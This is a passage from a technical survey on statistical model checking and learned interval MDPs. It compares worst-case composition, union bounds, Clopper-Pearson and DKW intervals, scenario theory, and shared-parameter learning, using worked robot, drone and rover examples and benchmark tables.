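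The scenario approach suits systems that will operate in many environments, such as a drone that flies in all seasons or a protocol that runs over channels of varying quality. A worst-case analysis can be useless for these systems, because it may show only that the drone can't fly in a hurricane. But the samples must be independent draws from the conditions the system will face. A thousand consecutive days of weather records contain far fewer than a thousand independent observations, since one stormy day tends to follow another. If the climate changes or the operator moves the drone to another valley, the guarantee no longer applies.

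Cubuktepe et al. and Badings et al. also let the drone use a different policy in every environment. This assumes that the operator can measure the day's weather and compute a new policy before take-off. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead looks for one policy for all the sampled environments, so the policy itself is fitted to the samples.

### When each sampled environment is known only from data

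So far the verifier has known every transition probability in a sampled environment. In practice, the engineers may learn about each day's wind only from the drone's flights that day. Each environment is then an unknown MDP, as in the earlier sections, and the engineers can sample only a limited number of environments.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, combine the two sources of error for a policy fixed in advance. For each of N environments, they build an interval MDP from recorded runs by the standard method, with a failure probability of γ. They use the policy's robust value on this interval MDP as the lower bound for that environment. They report the lowest of the N bounds as the guaranteed value, and a limit ε on the share of environments where the policy does worse.

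The simplest proof would require all N lower bounds to be correct. With N = 300 and γ = 0.0001, they all hold with probability at least 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 0.97. This leaves up to a 3% chance of error, even without the error from sampling environments, and Schnitzer and colleagues allow only 1% in total.

Their solution is to let a few of the lower bounds be wrong. If at most m are, then at most m of the N true values can be below the guaranteed value, because every correct bound is at least as high as the lowest one. The claim can therefore fail in only two ways:

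- More than m of the interval MDPs miss their true MDPs. The chance of this is at most the probability of more than m successes in N trials with success probability γ.
- At most m of the samples come from the worst ε of environments. The chance of this is the probability of at most m successes in N trials with success probability ε.

The verifier adds these two probabilities, sets the sum equal to δ and solves for ε. This doesn't require identifying which bounds are wrong. With N = 300, γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, allowing one wrong bound gives ε ≈ 0.022 and allowing two gives about 0.028. If the environments were known exactly, ε would be 0.015.

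Schnitzer and colleagues drew 600 environments for most of their benchmarks, learned a policy on half of them and used the other 300 for the guarantee. They recorded up to a million runs in each environment. The table shows results for three models whose value is the probability of reaching a goal safely.

| Model | Lowest true value in the 300 environments | Guaranteed value | Bound on the share below it | Measured share below it |
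| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 0.027 | 0.004 |

The guaranteed values are close to the true ones, as expected with so many runs. The results don't show that a few flights per day would provide enough data.

The bound on the share is seven to nine times the measured share, so it looks loose. Most of this gap would remain even if the engineers knew every environment exactly. On average, 1/301 (0.0033) of the distribution lies below the worst of 300 samples, which agrees with the measurements, but a claim at 99% confidence also has to cover the unlucky cases where the worst sample isn't very bad.

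A smaller γ would probably have given a better result. With γ = 10⁻⁶, all 300 lower bounds hold together with probability at least 0.9997, so the simplest proof works and gives ε ≈ 0.0153, almost the same as for known environments. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the intervals would have to be only about 10% wider, even if each of the drone model's 86,912 transitions needed its own share of γ. The guaranteed value is within 0.001 of the true one, so the wider intervals would hardly change it. Allowing some wrong bounds is more useful when the engineers can't make γ so small, or when N is very large.

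Schnitzer and colleagues also let the user ignore the worst few environments, which increases ε. For the drone, ignoring five raises the bound on the share from 0.027 to 0.052, and ignoring ten raises it to 0.075. The user has to choose in advance how many to ignore, because the theorem covers only one number at a time.

The method accepts any lower bound on the policy's value that holds with probability at least 1−γ in each environment, so it doesn't depend on using the union bound within each one. The lower bound can even be computed without a model of the transitions.

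### Scenario bounds for a single transition

Some methods that estimate each transition separately also use scenario theory. Badings and other researchers used it to build transition probability intervals for systems with continuous states. Each sample is an observed outcome of one action rather than a whole model, and the method counts how many samples miss a given next state. These intervals must still be combined with a union bound.

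Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that, with n samples and a failure probability of δ, this interval is exactly the Clopper-Pearson interval for δ/n, which makes it weaker than the one for δ. The division by n has the same origin as the division by N for discarded environments. It is just as unnecessary, because the question of whether the system moved to a particular next state doesn't change after the engineers see the data.

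For one corridor segment at δ = 0.05, the scenario interval runs from about 0.970 to 0.998. This is narrower than the interval from Hoeffding's inequality but about twice as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. For single transitions, the scenario approach has no advantage over the older Clopper-Pearson method.

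## Testing whole runs without learning a model

The scenario approach records a single pass or fail for each sampled environment instead of working with individual transitions. Engineers with one unknown system can do the same for each of its runs. They fix the policy, run the system k times from its initial state, count the runs that satisfy the property, and compute one confidence interval for the probability of satisfying it. The claim depends on no other estimate, so they can use the whole failure budget for this interval. Statistical model checking originally meant this procedure, and many tools still use it.

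Under a fixed policy, each run satisfies the property with the same probability p, which is the value that the engineers want to know. If the runs are independent, the tester is again tossing one coin k times, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough to estimate p to within ε:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,450 runs.

As in the scenario approach, the number of states does not appear in the formula. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people the pollster asks and not on the size of the population. The transitions determine p and the length of a run, but two systems with the same p produce the same distribution of successes. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points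 out that the system doesn't even need the memoryless property of a Markov model. In the corridor, merging all ten segments into one step amounted to testing whole runs, which is why it gave the highest guarantee.

### Choosing a valid interval

A single confidence interval can still miss the true value more often than its stated confidence level allows. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found this problem in many of the eleven tools they surveyed. Eight tools let the user fix the number of runs, and five of these had a default method with guaranteed coverage. Ten let the user fix ε and automatically determined when to stop, but only two of these had such a default.

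The unsound methods include the Wald, plain Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, all of which approximate the distribution of the count by a normal distribution. For example, if a system fails on one run in 1,000 and the engineers make 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that they see no failure. The Wald interval then has zero width, so they would report a failure probability of exactly 0. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction does much better, but its coverage still falls slightly short of the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1.

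Most of the tools that automatically determine the number of runs recompute a confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the sample size then depends on the results.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval with the number of runs fixed beforehand. The interval is widest when half the runs succeed, so the verifier can calculate how many runs are enough in that case. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 9,701 runs, a little over half the number required by Hoeffding's inequality. If the true probability is near 0.9, the same number of runs gives a half-width of about 0.006.

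A two-step test can reduce the number of runs further. Suppose that 452 of 500 pilot runs succeed. Using 0.005 of the failure budget, the engineers can conclude that p lies between about 0.86 and 0.94. Even if p is 0.86, about 5,000 new runs are enough for a half-width of 0.01 with the remaining 0.045 of the budget. The total is about 5,500 runs instead of 9,701.

### Why average rewards are harder

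Engineers often want an average instead of a probability, such as the average energy a run uses. Each run then produces a number that may have no upper limit, and a very rare but very large result can dominate the average.

Budde and colleagues give an example where the true average is 1 because one run in 1,000 earns a reward of 1,000 and the others earn nothing. With 500 runs, there is a 61% chance of never seeing the reward, in which case the standard interval for an average contains only 0. They measured the interval's coverage at about 39%, although its stated level was 95%. Failures were milder on ordinary benchmarks. Over 44 reward problems with 1,000 runs each, the coverage of the standard 95% interval was significantly too low on ten, with a minimum of 90.8%. When sampling stopped once the interval was narrow enough, the minimum fell to 72.3%.

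If every run's total reward must lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality still works, but the interval is b − a times as wide. For a property with a time limit, the verifier can set b to the highest reward per step times the number of steps. This bound is often far above the rewards seen in practice.

Budde and colleagues therefore recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality when the number of runs, k, is fixed. With probability at least 1−δ, the observed share of runs at or below a threshold is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) of the true share, for all thresholds at once. For 18,445 runs and δ = 0.05, that margin is 1%. The verifier then gets a lower bound on the average by replacing the highest 1% of the results with a, the lowest possible result, and an upper bound by replacing the lowest 1% with b, the highest possible result. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's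 and can be half as wide. On the 44 benchmarks, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as DKW's.

Without a time limit there is usually no b. Budde and colleagues prove that limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the reward per step are enough in theory. However, for a five-state chain with a smallest probability of 0.05, their calculation must allow for runs of more than 500 million steps. As a practical alternative, they report only a lower bound, replacing the highest results with 0. This bound approaches the true average as k grows, and on the benchmarks the gap between them shrank by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in runs. A lower bound is useful for income but not for energy use, where the engineers need to know how high the average might be.

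### Runs that may never end

A robot that hasn't reached the dock after an hour may still get there. If the engineers only need a lower bound on the probability that it ever does, they can set a deadline and count every unfinished run as a failure. The robot can't be more likely to reach the dock before the deadline than to reach it at all, so the bound is valid even if the engineers know nothing about the transitions.

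An upper bound is harder to obtain because the verifier has to establish that an unfinished run can no longer succeed. Daca and colleagues look for a set of states that the run keeps revisiting, and use p_min, the lower bound on transition probabilities from the black-box setting, to bound the chance that the run has missed a transition out of the set. With p_min = 0.01 and 500 visits to each state in the set, that chance is less than 1%.

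A run may pass through many such sets before it reaches one it can't leave. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits each time a new set appears, to limit the total chance of stopping wrongly. Earlier methods that used only p_min and the number of states fixed the run length in advance, and this length grew exponentially with the number of states.

The verifier has to store the visited states and reserve part of the failure budget for these decisions. Budde and colleagues' tool avoids both by assuming that a failed run ends in a single state that it cannot leave, which is true in most benchmark models.

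### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful if the true failure probability is one in a million. The engineers would need about three million runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than one in a million, and nearly 400 million runs to estimate it to within 10% of its value. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives failure probabilities from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻²⁰ or lower for highly reliable systems.

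The usual remedy is importance splitting, which divides a rare failure into less rare stages. Suppose that a machine fails only after a small fault grows into a large one and the backup then breaks down, and that each of these three stages has probability 0.01 once the previous one has occurred. The tester simulates 10,000 runs, about 100 of which develop the small fault, then saves the states of those runs and starts 10,000 new runs from them. About 100 of these develop the large fault, and the tester starts another 10,000 runs from their states to see how often the backup breaks down. Multiplying the three proportions gives an estimate near one in a million from 30,000 partial runs. With 30,000 ordinary runs, the tester would have a 97% chance of seeing no failure.

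The tester needs a system that can restart from a saved state. A simulator can do this, but most physical systems can't. The program also needs an importance function, which scores how close each state is to failure. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good one highly non-trivial.

Importance sampling instead changes the model so that failures happen more often, then weights the results to correct for the change. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) warns that the error of this estimate is hard to bound formally unless the changed model is known to be perfect, whereas useful confidence intervals exist for splitting. Neither method automatically guarantees coverage, and Budde and colleagues leave extending their sound methods to rare events for future work.

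### New properties on the same runs

A list of passes and fails covers only the property that the engineers tested. If they record each run in full, they can check other properties on the same runs and divide δ among all the properties. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten properties chosen in advance, each with an error of at most 0.01, take about 30,000 runs, compared with 18,450 for one property.

Some families of properties can be tested together without dividing the allowed error probability among them. If the engineers record how long each run takes, they can use the DKW inequality to bound the probability of finishing within t minutes for every t at once. The original 18,450 runs are enough to bound all these probabilities to within 0.01.

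A new policy usually needs new runs, because the recorded runs contain only the consequences of the actions that the old policy chose.

### When nobody has fixed the policy

Some choices in an MDP can be outside the engineers' control, such as the order in which computers on a network act or the moves of an attacker. A safety claim then has to hold under every policy, and even twenty states with two actions each allow 1,048,576 policies. Testing runs with random choices gives the probability only for those random choices, which may be far from the worst case.

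*Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins et al., 2012) searches for a policy that breaks a safety limit and then tests it. The user sets a limit θ on the probability of some undesirable event within a bounded number of steps. The program starts with random choices and samples runs. For each state-action pair, it computes the share of the runs through that pair in which the event occurred, then makes the actions with the highest shares more likely. It repeats this for a number of rounds, typically 30 with 2,000 runs each. It then fixes the most likely action in every state and tests whether the event's probability under this policy exceeds θ. If so, the policy is a counterexample. If not, the program starts again, and after a set number of failed searches it returns "Probably True".

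They compared the method with PRISM's exact calculation of the highest probability. In the table, CSMA and WLAN are network protocols, and the last column gives the time PRISM took.

| Model | Limit θ | Searches that found a violation | Average time | Exact method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WLAN, backoff limit 5 | 0.15 | all | 11 s | 1.6 s |
| CSMA, 4 stations, backoff limit 4 | 0.90 | all | 69 s | 16,244 s |
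| CSMA, 4 stations, backoff limit 6 | 0.95 | some | 259 s | timed out |
| Two robots on a 75 × 75 grid | 0.99 | some | 2,677 s | timed out |

The method can be much faster than the exact calculation on large models. But in the last two rows, some executions found a violation while others returned "Probably True" for the same claim, even after ten restarts. On large random models without regular structure, the best policies found after five hours typically reached a probability of around 20%, although more than 60% was possible.

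The confidence in "Probably True" depends on q, the probability that one search finds a near-worst policy. The user has to assume q because the samples don't reveal it. T independent searches all miss with probability (1−q)^T, so ten searches all miss about 0.1% of the time if q = 0.5, but about 90% of the time if q = 0.01. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) also objects that the search doesn't converge to the true optimum in general, and that repeating the final test will eventually produce a false counterexample. Dividing the error probability among the repeated tests would fix only the second problem.

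Their own approach, lightweight scheduler sampling, draws whole policies at random ("scheduler" is another word for policy). An integer identifies each policy. At every step, the program feeds this integer and the run's history into a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-size number, and uses that number to pick the action. Because the same integer and history always produce the same action, the program can test one policy over many runs without storing a table of its actions.

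If the tester draws M policies and wants all M estimates to be within ε at once, each policy needs

N = ln( 2 / (1 − (1−δ)^(1/M)) ) / (2ε²)

runs. For M = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 53,000, or 53 million runs in total. "Smart" sampling reduces this by giving every policy a few runs at first, discarding the worse half and dividing the next batch among the rest. D'Argenio and colleagues report that 100,000 runs per round were enough on their case studies for an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence.

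This confidence applies only to the policies that the program drew. If half of all policies are close to the worst case, ten draws will almost certainly include one of them, but if the worst policy requires one particular combination of the twenty choices in the earlier example, 1,000 draws have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. The number of available integers is a smaller concern, since Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, estimate that a typical implementation covers around 10¹⁹ policies, far more than anyone will test.

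Both methods give a one-sided bound. If the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.9 under some policy, the best policy does at least as well, which is enough if the engineers can install that policy. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.1, the worst attack is at least that bad. To rule out a worse one, the verifier needs a bound that covers every policy, such as one computed from an interval MDP.

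### Compared with a learned model

For one fixed policy and one property that isn't rare, testing whole runs usually takes fewer samples, because the sample size doesn't grow with the model and the bound doesn't assume that every transition is at its worst at once. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches on Markov chains and found that learning a model may be less effective within the same time limit. Their task was harder than the one in earlier sections, because their programs had to work out the states as well as the probabilities.

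Learning a model takes less testing when the engineers want to compare many policies. With twenty states and two actions in each, they have 40 state-action pairs to test, and one set of intervals covers all 1,048,576 policies and any property they think of later. If they test whole runs instead, they need new runs for every new policy.

A learned model can also use component tests, which matters most for rare failures. In the machine with three stages of failure, suppose engineers test each stage separately and see 100 transitions to the next stage in 10,000 tests per stage. Dividing δ = 0.05 among three one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds gives an upper bound of about 0.0123 on each transition probability, so the failure probability is at most 1.9 in a million. Testing 30,000 complete runs without a failure would show only that it is below 1 in 10,000.

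Access to the real system can determine which method is practical, regardless of how many samples each needs. To test whole runs, engineers need the complete system, the final policy and a way to return to the same starting conditions each time, and they may have to let real failures happen. They can instead learn a model from old logs of other policies, as long as those logs include the relevant actions often enough. Kueffner and colleagues observe that whole-run testing of Markov chains is mostly for systems that are known and easy to simulate but too large to solve, while learning an MDP is for systems with unknown probabilities, where each sample may be hard to obtain.

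The main risk of a learned model is that its states leave out something important. Suppose that on one segment crossing in ten, the corridor robot hits a bump that knocks it out of line, lowering its chance of crossing the next segment from 0.99 to 0.80. The engineers tested each segment with an aligned robot, so they would still estimate 0.99 for every segment. But the true probability of crossing the whole corridor would be about 0.76, below the 0.80 they certified at 95% confidence. More segment tests would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting this error.

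The engineers could add the robot's alignment to the state if they knew it mattered. Wang and colleagues describe algorithms that look for this kind of dependence by extending the recorded history whenever a longer history predicts the next observation noticeably better. Each extension splits the data among more states, leaving fewer samples for each.

Whole runs automatically include the effect of the bumps. They still have to be independent and start from the same conditions, so damage that accumulates from one run to the next would invalidate them too. Engineers who rely on a learned model can also use whole runs to check it. If the true crossing probability were 0.76, 400 runs would typically put the 95% upper bound just below 0.80, contradicting the certified value.

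## How much conservatism comes from the split and how much from worst-case composition

For the corridor, a thousand complete crossings support a higher guarantee than ten thousand segment tests combined in a learned model. Most of the loss arises when the verifier combines the intervals, because it takes the harmful end of every interval at once. A smaller part comes from the union bound, which divides δ among thousands of intervals and so widens each one.

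Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed for an interval of a given width is proportional to ln(2m/δ) when m intervals share δ equally, so each tenfold increase in m adds only 2.3 to the logarithm. When a million intervals share δ = 0.05, each distribution needs only about 4.7 times as many samples as a single interval would. With the same number of samples, the intervals are about 2.2 times as wide.

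The next table shows how much the split lowers the bound on the crossing probability in the corridor. Each entry is a lower bound computed from two-sided intervals with a total δ of 0.05.

| Interval | Ten segments, δ divided by ten | Ten segments, δ not divided | 1,000 complete runs, 904 successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

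For the first entry, the half-width is √(ln(400)/2000) ≈ 0.055, so each segment's lower end is about 0.935, and 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.51. The middle column isolates the effect of the split. It is not a proven guarantee, because ten 95% intervals might all hold at once only 60% of the time.

With Hoeffding intervals, the guarantee is 0.39 below the estimate of 0.904. Undoing the split recovers 0.07 of this, and testing complete runs recovers another 0.28. The remaining 0.04 is sampling error. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the three parts are about 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02.

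Even these figures exaggerate the effect of the split. If the engineers tested complete runs but used only a tenth of δ, the two bounds would be 0.85 and 0.87, so the smaller share would account for a loss of only about 0.01. The split has a larger effect in the learned model because it slightly reduces all ten lower ends, and multiplying them compounds the loss.

### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

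A first-order calculation shows how much the combination matters. An error e in one segment's estimate changes the crossing probability by about 0.91·e, since the other nine segments multiply to about 0.91. The standard error of each estimate is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1000) ≈ 0.0031,

so a typical error in one segment shifts the result by about 0.0029. If all ten estimates err by this much in the same direction, the shifts add up to 0.029. But the tests are independent, so some estimates will be too high and others too low. The standard error of the total is then only √10 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.0091.

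Subtracting 1.96 of these standard errors from 0.904 gives a lower bound of about 0.89, close to the bound from complete runs. For a chain of m equally tested segments, the worst-case error grows in proportion to m, while the typical error grows in proportion to √m.

The model's estimate itself loses no accuracy. If the robot makes 1,000 runs from the entrance, of which 990 survive the first segment and 980 of those survive the second, the first two observed frequencies multiply to 990/1000 × 980/990 = 980/1000. Multiplying the frequencies for all the segments gives the share of runs that crossed. The same equality holds for a fixed policy in a model with loops, provided that every run continues until it reaches the goal or a dead end, because the recorded arrivals and departures then balance at every other state. The learned model and the whole-run test therefore give exactly the same estimate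 from the same data and differ only in the margin subtracted from it.

The 0.89 can't simply replace the 0.80, because it treats the counts as normally distributed and the value as a linear function of the errors. Both approximations become accurate as the number of tests grows, but there is no general rule for how many tests are enough. In the corridor, with true crossing probabilities of 0.99, a one-sided claim that should be false 2.5% of the time would be false about 3.6% of the time. With ten tests per segment, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure anywhere. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the engineers would certify a crossing probability of 1.

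### When the split is necessary

The standard error of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard errors, even if the errors are correlated. So with enough data, the worst-case bound for one fixed policy is wide enough without any split, as long as the value depends smoothly on the probabilities. The table's 0.83 for the corridor is also conservative, although the usual proof doesn't cover it.

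This argument fails when the verifier takes a maximum over actions. In the earlier example with ten equally good routes to the dock, taking the best of ten undivided 95% lower bounds produced a false claim about 40% of the time. The value depends on only one route at a time, so the other routes' margins can't make up for an error. The split is therefore most useful where the model has many alternatives and least useful along a chain, where combining the lower ends already gives more protection than the stated confidence requires.

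### How often is such a guarantee false?

For the corridor, we can bound the actual probability that a claim like the 0.80 one is wrong. Suppose again that every segment's true crossing probability is 0.99. Even if the robot passes all 1,000 tests of a segment, the 99.5% Clopper-Pearson interval still allows a probability of about 0.006 of getting stuck, and each observed failure adds at least 0.001. The claim is wrong only if the product of the ten lower ends exceeds the true value, which would require at most about 40 failures across all the tests, when 100 are expected. The chance of this is below one in ten billion, compared with the stated δ of one in twenty.

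The union bound accounts for almost none of that difference, since the product rule would raise the joint confidence of the ten intervals only from 0.950 to 0.951. The difference comes far more from the fact that one wrong interval rarely makes the final claim wrong. In about one test programme in 200, at least one segment's lower end would be above 0.99, but the other nine lower ends would almost always more than offset this. Even without the split, the claim would be false in fewer than one programme in 10,000.

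Published experiments are consistent with this but are much too small to measure error probabilities like these. In the full results of Ashok and colleagues, the reported bounds contain the true value on all twenty benchmark entries, whether or not the graph was known. Petrik and Russell saw no false bound on their two complete MDPs. Twenty correct results are likely whether the error probability is 1% or one in a billion. To measure coverage, an experimenter would have to repeat the whole procedure on many independent data sets from each known model, and include models where many actions have nearly the same value.

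### Longer paths

In the next table, the engineers divide the same corridor more finely. The robot still drives about the same total distance in the tests, because driving a hundred short segments 1,000 times each covers the same distance as driving ten long ones 1,000 times each. The bounds use Clopper-Pearson intervals and typical results.

| Segments | Failures per 1,000 tests of each | Guarantee with the split | Without the split |
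| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The robot is the same in every row, and the estimate is always about 0.90. With a hundred segments, the split does lower the guarantee substantially, but the way the bounds are combined still lowers it more. Hoeffding intervals would reduce the guarantee in the last row to about 0.001, because they are no narrower for a segment that almost never fails.

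An exact formula shows how errors accumulate in any model under a fixed policy. Let P and V be the true probabilities and values, and P′ and V′ those of another model with the same graph in which dead ends have value 0. Then, at the initial state,

V − V′ = expected total, over the steps of a true run, of Σ (P(r) − P′(r)) · V′(r),

where r runs over the possible next states at each step. Every step contributes the amount by which the wrong probabilities distort the average at that point. The errors at a state-action pair sum to zero and the values lie between 0 and 1, so a step can contribute at most η/2, where η is the largest total absolute error at any pair. The error in the value is therefore at most

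(expected number of steps in a run) × η/2.

Meggendorfer and colleagues accordingly warn that the value may be less precise than the transition probabilities behind it.

### Loops

A model with only a few states can still have long runs. Suppose a robot wanders around a yard, and every minute it has a probability of 0.001 of finding the dock and 0.001 of falling into a pit. It wanders for 500 minutes on average and finds the dock with probability 0.5. If the model uses 0.0005 for the dock and 0.0015 for the pit, each probability is off by only 0.0005, but the calculated probability of finding the dock drops to 0.25. Here η is 0.001, so the formula's limit on the error is 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25, which is exactly the actual error.

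More generally, if a run from every state has probability at least q of ending within ℓ steps, its expected length is at most ℓ/q, so the error in the value is at most ℓη/(2q). The number of states doesn't appear in this bound. A model is hard to certify when it has a region that the system takes a long time to leave.

Suppose the engineers test 10,000 separate minutes in the yard, and the robot finds the dock in 10 of them and falls into the pit in another 10. If they divide δ = 0.05 among the three possible outcomes, the lowest chance of finding the dock is about 0.0004 and the highest chance of falling is about 0.0020, which gives a robust value of 0.16. Without the split, it would be 0.21. If they instead look only at the 20 minutes in which the robot left the yard, 10 of which ended at the dock, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.27. This is valid because, given the number of exits,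 each one leads to the dock with a probability equal to the value. Merging the loop into one large step removes the case that combines the lowest chance of finding the dock with the highest chance of falling.

The worst-case analysis of Ashok and colleagues gives a much more alarming picture. They prove that, with enough samples, their algorithm reaches any desired precision. To do this, they unroll the model into r steps, which removes the loops, and show that the error in the lower bound is at most

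2c · (1/p_min)^(|S|·r) · |S| · r,

where |S| is the number of states and c is the half-width of the intervals. The corridor has 12 states, including the exit and the state of being stuck. With ten steps and p_min = 0.01, the middle factor is 10²⁴⁰. For a value interval of width 0.1, the number of samples needed per segment would have nearly 490 digits.

This number comes from the way the proof bounds the error, so it isn't a realistic estimate of what the method needs. At each step, Ashok and colleagues replace the sum over successors by 1/p_min times its largest term, which multiplies the earlier error by 1/p_min. If the true probabilities are kept as weights instead, the error grows by at most 2c for each successor at each step, or 40c over the ten segments. The same precision would then take about 14 million samples per segment, which is still cautious but possible. Ashok and colleagues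 call their sample number practically infeasible and use it only to prove that a sufficient number exists.

Their experiments include an example of trouble with loops. On a Markov chain with only 41 states but a lot of looping, the algorithm had the graph and visited every state within thirty minutes, yet its bounds on the true value of 0.7 were 0.11 and 0.99. On an anonymity protocol with 1,198 states, the bounds were 0.051 and 0.056. Part of the difference may come from value iteration, which also converges slowly when runs are long, and the results don't separate this from the sampling error.

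### What the worst case pays for

The strongest defence of worst-case composition is that the engineers can reuse the ten segment intervals behind the 0.80 for any policy or property, while the 0.88 applies to only one of each. The intervals also need no normal approximation, so the guarantee holds at 50 tests as well as at 50,000. Errors stop cancelling when someone picks a policy because its estimates look good, since overestimated actions are more likely to be picked. The worst-case guarantee still holds in that case because it covers every policy.

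Some of the loss is unavoidable for a claim this broad. An ellipsoidal joint confidence region excludes the corner where all ten errors are large together. To first order, its lower bound for the corridor is about 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a box of intervals with the split and 0.89 when only the single property is covered. All three bounds use the same normal approximation. The ellipsoid covers every property that depends smoothly on the ten probabilities, so in a small model this breadth loosens the bound only slightly, and most of the loss comes from the shape of the box. With a hundred segments, however, the ellipsoid's margin would be almost six times the margin for a single property, so covering every property at once would loosen the bound a lot for a region of any shape.

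The box also makes computation easier because the worst probabilities can be chosen separately at each state-action pair, which is why robust value iteration works. An ellipsoid over the whole model ties the choices at different pairs together. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that finding the best robust policy against such a coupled set is NP-hard in general. In their 2026 work on robust parameter learning, they look for a compromise for models in which the probabilities are related to one another.

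### Learning shared parameters

Earlier, pooling the tests of ten identical segments raised the corridor guarantee to 0.88. Pooling leaves a single estimate, so any error is the same in all ten segments, and adding it up ten times is no longer pessimistic. The estimate also comes from ten times as much data, which reduces its error by a factor of √10. The total margin is therefore the same size as in a test of complete runs.

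Pooling works only for probabilities that are exactly equal. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities that are known functions of shared unknown parameters. In their example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover through two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The probability that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position.

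A small example with invented numbers shows what the formulas add. The verifier has computed these intervals from tests at three positions:

| Position | Formula | Interval from its own tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| B | 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| C | 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | 0.40 to 0.95 |

The formula for C is the average of the formulas for A and B, so the probability at C must lie between 0.70 and 0.80. This interval is less than a fifth as wide as the previous one and requires no new tests at C. It also uses no more of δ, because it is correct whenever the intervals for A and B are both correct.

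In a full model, every interval restricts the parameters in this way, and together the restrictions define a region of possible parameter values. If the formulas are linear, the verifier can find each formula's lowest and highest values over this region by solving two linear programs. This produces an ordinary interval MDP with narrower intervals. If the formulas contain products of parameters, Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with linear inequalities that every possible value satisfies. This enlarges the region slightly but keeps the guarantee.

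They compared the narrowed intervals with intervals that used only pooling. They computed both at 99.9% confidence from the same 100,000 simulated runs with random actions. The table shows the bounds on the value of the true model's best policy. This value is a probability for the rover and the aircraft and an expected total for the others.

| Model | States | Pooling only | With shared parameters |
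| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mars rover, smallest | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, largest | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game, largest | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement, largest | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Glider, largest | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |

Both columns use the same split, so these results are good evidence of how much the union bound matters. The rover model has 643 distinct formulas, and giving each interval the whole δ would narrow a Hoeffding interval by only about a quarter. Using the relationships between the formulas made the interval for the value about thirty times narrower. The lower bound of 0 in the first row is probably due to states that random actions rarely reached, where the formulas can supply information that the tests did not.

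The extra computation was usually modest. The smallest rover model, for example, took 115 seconds instead of 92. But models with many distinct formulas can take too long, and a betting model with 185,209 of them exceeded the two-hour limit. For such models, Schnitzer and colleagues also tried bounding only the parameters and calculating each probability from those bounds. This gave a range of 25.4 to 31.7 on the betting model, compared with 13 to 110 from pooling. However, this method discards the relationships between the parameters, and on the smallest engagement model it gave an upper bound of 5,422, compared with 49.3 from pooling.

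Even the best of these methods retains some worst-case composition, because the narrowed intervals still allow combinations of probabilities that no single parameter setting would produce. A tighter version requires the probabilities at each state-action pair to come from one possible setting, but the setting can differ between pairs. This narrowed the bounds on the smallest aircraft model from 0.719–0.767 to 0.725–0.761, but increased the running time from 6 to 47 seconds. It ran out of time on all three rover models. Requiring one setting for the whole model would remove the inconsistency completely, but this is the NP-hard problem again.

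All of this depends on the formulas being right. If they are, the region of possible parameters is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence that the formulas are wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest returning to the original intervals in that case. Those intervals should be computed without pooling, because pooling relies on the same formulas. A nonempty region doesn't prove that the formulas are correct. For example, if the rover also loses messages in dust storms, some setting of the two channel reliabilities may still fit every interval, and the narrower bounds could then exclude the true value.

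## Keeping the guarantee valid while data keep arriving

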